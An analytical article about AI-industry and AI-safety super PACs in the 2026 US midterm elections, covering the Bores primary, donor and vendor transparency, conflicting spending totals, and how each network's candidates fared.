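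Vlasto disagreed, saying that whatever support Bores had was "because of the direct financial investments" of Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds. The polls can't settle this, because the publicity and the supportive advertising arrived together. The attacks also led to both, since without them Public First would have had much less reason to spend $13 million on a state assemblyman. So the attack ads may have lost Bores votes even if being their target gained him more. Calvin's claim that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of a seat is plausible as a description of this net effect, if the backlash includes the money spent supporting him.

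Lasher's political backing and West Side origins seem the most likely reasons that he won, since neither side's advertising explains why he was the one who benefited. He had worked for Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and all three supported him. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)*. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead in March, when Leading the Future's own poll gave him 6%. He also came from the politically stronger side of the district, and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) treated the result mainly as a victory for the West Side. Bloomberg spent more than Think Big did, and his money helped to make these advantages known. The AI fight probably explains why Bores finished so close behind Lasher and so far ahead of two much more famous candidates.

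### The lesson for other legislators

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He also supports a moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million on a race whose winner was likely to vote much as Bores would have on AI. Perhaps for this reason, Vlasto did not celebrate the result. He told Axios only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Bores told his supporters that "we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten".

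Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". He thought Leading the Future was giving other politicians a fairly narrow warning, against leading a push for regulation without the industry's input.

Bores doesn't quite fit the warning, since he had sought the industry's input and made concessions to get it. Unlike Lasher, though, he wrote the bill and made it his cause. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voting for AI rules is safe but being known for them is dangerous. One defeat in an eight-way primary is weak evidence even for that, because most of the candidates were bound to lose. Months earlier, a person familiar with AI election spending had described the strategy to Scola as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory".

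But the warning could work even if it was not well founded. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in a group of about 20 state lawmakers who share notes on technology bills, told Scola in March that the pressure had made them more eager to help one another. Priestley also called it "terrifying" and said, "We're all pretty nervous." On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Stewart's home state of Utah, won his race for the state Senate. The White House had pressured Fiefia to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned openly against AI super PAC money.

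## The spending race and the election results

Both networks announced fundraising totals far larger than the sums in their FEC filings. In April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The largest donations on record total about half of that. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman. Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale gave to the network's party arms instead.

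Some of the missing $65 million may have gone to groups that don't have to report their donors to the FEC. The $140 million covered affiliated groups, one of which, Build American AI, is a nonprofit. The total may also include pledges, since the network advertised $100 million in commitments on the day it launched. Little new money seems to have reached the main super PAC that spring. It had roughly $51 million at the end of March, transferred $20 million to its two arms, and had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

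Public First Action's announced $80 million is even harder to check. Carson told Axios in April that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in hand, but his statement is the only evidence for it. Anthropic, the only large donor to have come forward, gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC called Public First on 4 May. The gift became news only in July, when *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it from the quarterly filings. The donor list in Citation Needed's *Public First* shows about $3.2 million from Amodei and five colleagues, including $999,900 from one member of the technical staff. Axios found that employees of Google and OpenAI also gave to the super PAC, which supports at least part of what Carson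 had said about his donors.

Anthropic's money and its employees' money came with different conditions. The company earmarked its February gift so that it could not be used to "influence federal elections", as quoted in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The gift therefore could not pay for an ad telling people to vote for Bores or Maloy, though Amodei's million could. Press accounts often blur this distinction. Sledge writes that the money cannot go on elections at all, but the quoted wording mentions only federal ones. Citation Needed makes the opposite mistake by describing the super PACs as funded chiefly by Anthropic.

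The restricted money may still have helped indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's polling and issue ads, other donors' gifts can go to the super PACs. A 501(c)(4) also cannot make election work its main activity, so spending more on public education allows it to spend more on elections.

### Hidden donors and hidden vendors

Suppose a donor who wants to help Bores anonymously gives $1 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, which passes it to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy. The super PAC names the nonprofit as the source in its FEC filing, buys an ad and reports the cost. A voter who looks up the ad can trace the money to the nonprofit, but the public record doesn't identify the original donor.

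Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million had taken this route by the spring of 2026. That money must have come from unnamed donors, because Anthropic, the nonprofit's only named donor, had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. Axios reported that the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy between April and June. The total was therefore probably around $15 million by midsummer.

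Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but that doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency. A better defence, which Transformer partly concedes, is that secrecy about a dangerous AI model and secrecy about a campaign donor are different problems, and that Public First exists to deal with the first. Still, the group accuses its rival of hiding its aims, and its own donors' anonymity weakens that accusation.

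Leading the Future named its super PACs' donors but was less open about who received the money. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. American Mission paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. Each recipient supposedly provided everything from advertising production to consulting.

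Super PACs have to report whom they pay. In May, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that the two companies hid the real vendors. Shanna Ports, a lawyer there, said it was possible that those vendors "don't want to be identified in FEC reports". One possible reason, though this is a guess, is that some consultants don't want Democratic clients to know they work for an AI super PAC. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints in 2026.

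### Why the national totals differ

Estimates of what AI groups spent on the midterms range widely, mostly because they stop at different dates and include different groups.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | Michigan Public, from OpenSecrets | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races | 22 June |
| $44 million | CNBC | The two largest networks, on 40 candidates | End of June |
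| $50.7 million | Sledge | The two networks, primaries only | Late October |
| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | AI-focused super PACs' independent expenditures | 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan, from Molly White's tracker | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | 5 November |

The last two both run to election week and still differ by nearly $7 million. Each tracker decides which committees to include, and some record late spending faster than others. For example, Gage found $3.2 million for one South Carolina candidate in FEC records when press reports already put the figure at $4.8 million. A $1.6 million gap in a single race would explain about a quarter of the difference.

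Transformer counted $44.4 million in spending by the "pro-safety" side and $27.9 million by the "pro-innovation" side. The safety side's lead is surprising because Leading the Future was supposed to be the richer network. But the safety total covers several groups outside Public First, including Chris Larsen's committee for Bores and two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which mostly attacked candidates they saw as close to the AI industry. Leading the Future also left much of its money unspent.

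All the totals exclude the nonprofits' issue ads, which don't count as independent expenditures, and spending on state races, which the FEC doesn't oversee, such as the $3 million that Leading the Future sent to a Florida committee early in 2026. The totals also predate the post-election reports, which are due on 3 December and cover 15 October to 23 November, according to the *FEC Form 3X* (2026) of MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC. Those reports will add more information about late donors than about ads, because super PACs have to report large ad purchases within a day or two.

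### Stewart's candidates

Going into the general election, Defending Our Values, Stewart's half of the network, had spent $7.4 million of Public First's $23.3 million, according to Citation Needed. Carson's half had spent more, but $13.2 million of that went on Bores. Excluding that money, Stewart's half had spent about three times as much as Carson's.

Defending Our Values had one clear winner in November, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. It had spent roughly $250,000 on him before his May primary. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, spent almost $13.5 million against his independent opponent, Dan Osborn, in the general election. Stewart's group can hardly claim to have decided the race.

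In Texas, Carlos De La Cruz received $1.5 million in support, more than any other Republican on the network's list. He lost in the 35th District, and Alex Mealer, whom the super PAC also backed, lost in the 9th. Texas Republicans had redrawn both districts in 2025 to make them easier for their party to win.

In July, Stewart's group backed Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, both in crowded Republican primaries. It considered both races critical to keeping the Republican majority in the House, according to Fox News' *Two House races take center stage* (2026). It spent about $960,000 on Marques. Its most expensive race was Singer's, where it spent $857,000 supporting him and $740,000 attacking one of his Republican rivals, Daniel Franzese. Marques and Singer both lost in November, and the Republicans lost the House.

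The super PAC also spent nearly $1 million on Celeste Maloy, almost all of it on ads for her June primary in Utah, and about $800,000 on Kevin Hern's Senate campaign in Oklahoma. Gage calls Ricketts "the exception" among the network's losing Republicans but leaves Maloy and Hern out of the tally.

These defeats reflect less on Stewart's judgement than they seem to. Public First spent nothing on general election races until late October, so nearly all of his super PAC's money went on primaries. De La Cruz, Mealer, Marques and Singer all won their nominations, and the money may have helped. They then faced a general electorate in a very bad year for Republicans.

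By contrast, Carson's candidates Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California all won in November. The two arms shared a parent organization, a cause and many donors, and their candidates differed mainly in party. This is the best reason to think that party decided the results. Supporting both parties also had a drawback, because Stewart's arm was spending to protect the Republican majority while Carson's was helping Democrats who would end it.

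### Leading the Future's losses and safe wins

Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general election races, and all three lost. It spent the most, $4.8 million through two of its super PACs, to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Stan reports that Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. American Mission also spent $590,000 on Republican Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st District, and the network backed Republican Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st.

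Most of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats. An exception was Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat who won the Florida district where Stewart's group had backed Singer. His win is weak evidence for either side in the contest over AI, because a Democrat was likely to do well there in 2026 whoever paid for the ads.

The network had mixed results in the primaries too. In Illinois, Think Big spent more than $1 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case, and he lost to Donna Miller. Fortune (2026) reported that Carson's Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against Jackson. That is probably a mistake, since Citation Needed shows no spending by the Public First network against any Democrat.

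### What a win rate can show

A super PAC can easily build an impressive record by spending modest sums on candidates who are going to win anyway. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy and shows how it worked for Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future. A Fairshake spokesman boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White separated the races by difficulty and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Fairshake had spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

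In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning to one party, and treats the rest as likely or safe. Leading the Future's overall record is respectable, but it lost all three of its competitive races. Spending on a safe seat can't show that a donor is able to change who wins, though it may still be worthwhile if it earns the gratitude of a member of Congress.

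The same caution applies to the losses. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in November, and outside groups' success depended on which party they supported. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) measured the share of each group's general election spending that backed winners. The share was 3% of $345 million for SLF PAC, the main Republican super PAC in Senate races, and 100% of $281 million for WinSenate, a Democratic one. The gap doesn't measure how good their ads were.

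The three candidates Leading the Future backed who lost competitive races were all Republicans, so the Democratic wave could explain all three losses. It could also explain much of the success of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance. All 11 candidates they opposed in the general election lost, and only one of the 11 was a Democrat.

There is better evidence elsewhere that AI mattered to voters. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which carried no party labels. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though this probably overstates the effect, since people asked about one issue tend to call it important. Whatever anger voters felt did not save the Republicans whom Stewart's group had backed for wanting safeguards. Most of their ads had never mentioned AI, so many voters would not have known that these candidates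 differed from other Republicans on the issue.

### The retreat, and 2028

The networks had largely avoided competitive races in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Graham's was the only close race in which Leading the Future had spent any of that money, and the group had $34 million in the bank at its last report. The final share for contested races was somewhat higher than 5%, because the $4.8 million spent for Graham alone was 6% of the $79 million in White's tracker.

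Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had received help from an AI super PAC. But the poll was commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, whose declared purpose is to make AI money toxic.

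Evidence from the industry's own side is more persuasive. After the Bores race, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in that way, according to a news article republished by Encode. Stan reports that in October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman had some reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular super PAC, but his remark was still striking because OpenAI's president had helped fund the group.

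Part of the retreat may have been planned from the start. A network that copies Fairshake will put much of its money into safe seats, where the primary decides who goes to Congress and a few hundred thousand dollars can make a large difference. That doesn't explain why the network left so much money unspent.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and said that "2028 will show who actually cares". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", without mentioning its own Republicans. Carson said, "We showed our might." Stewart's super PAC has more rebuilding to do than Carson's. It had less than $315,000 in the bank at the end of June, before the Alabama and Florida primaries, and it will depend on donors who saw most of its November candidates lose.
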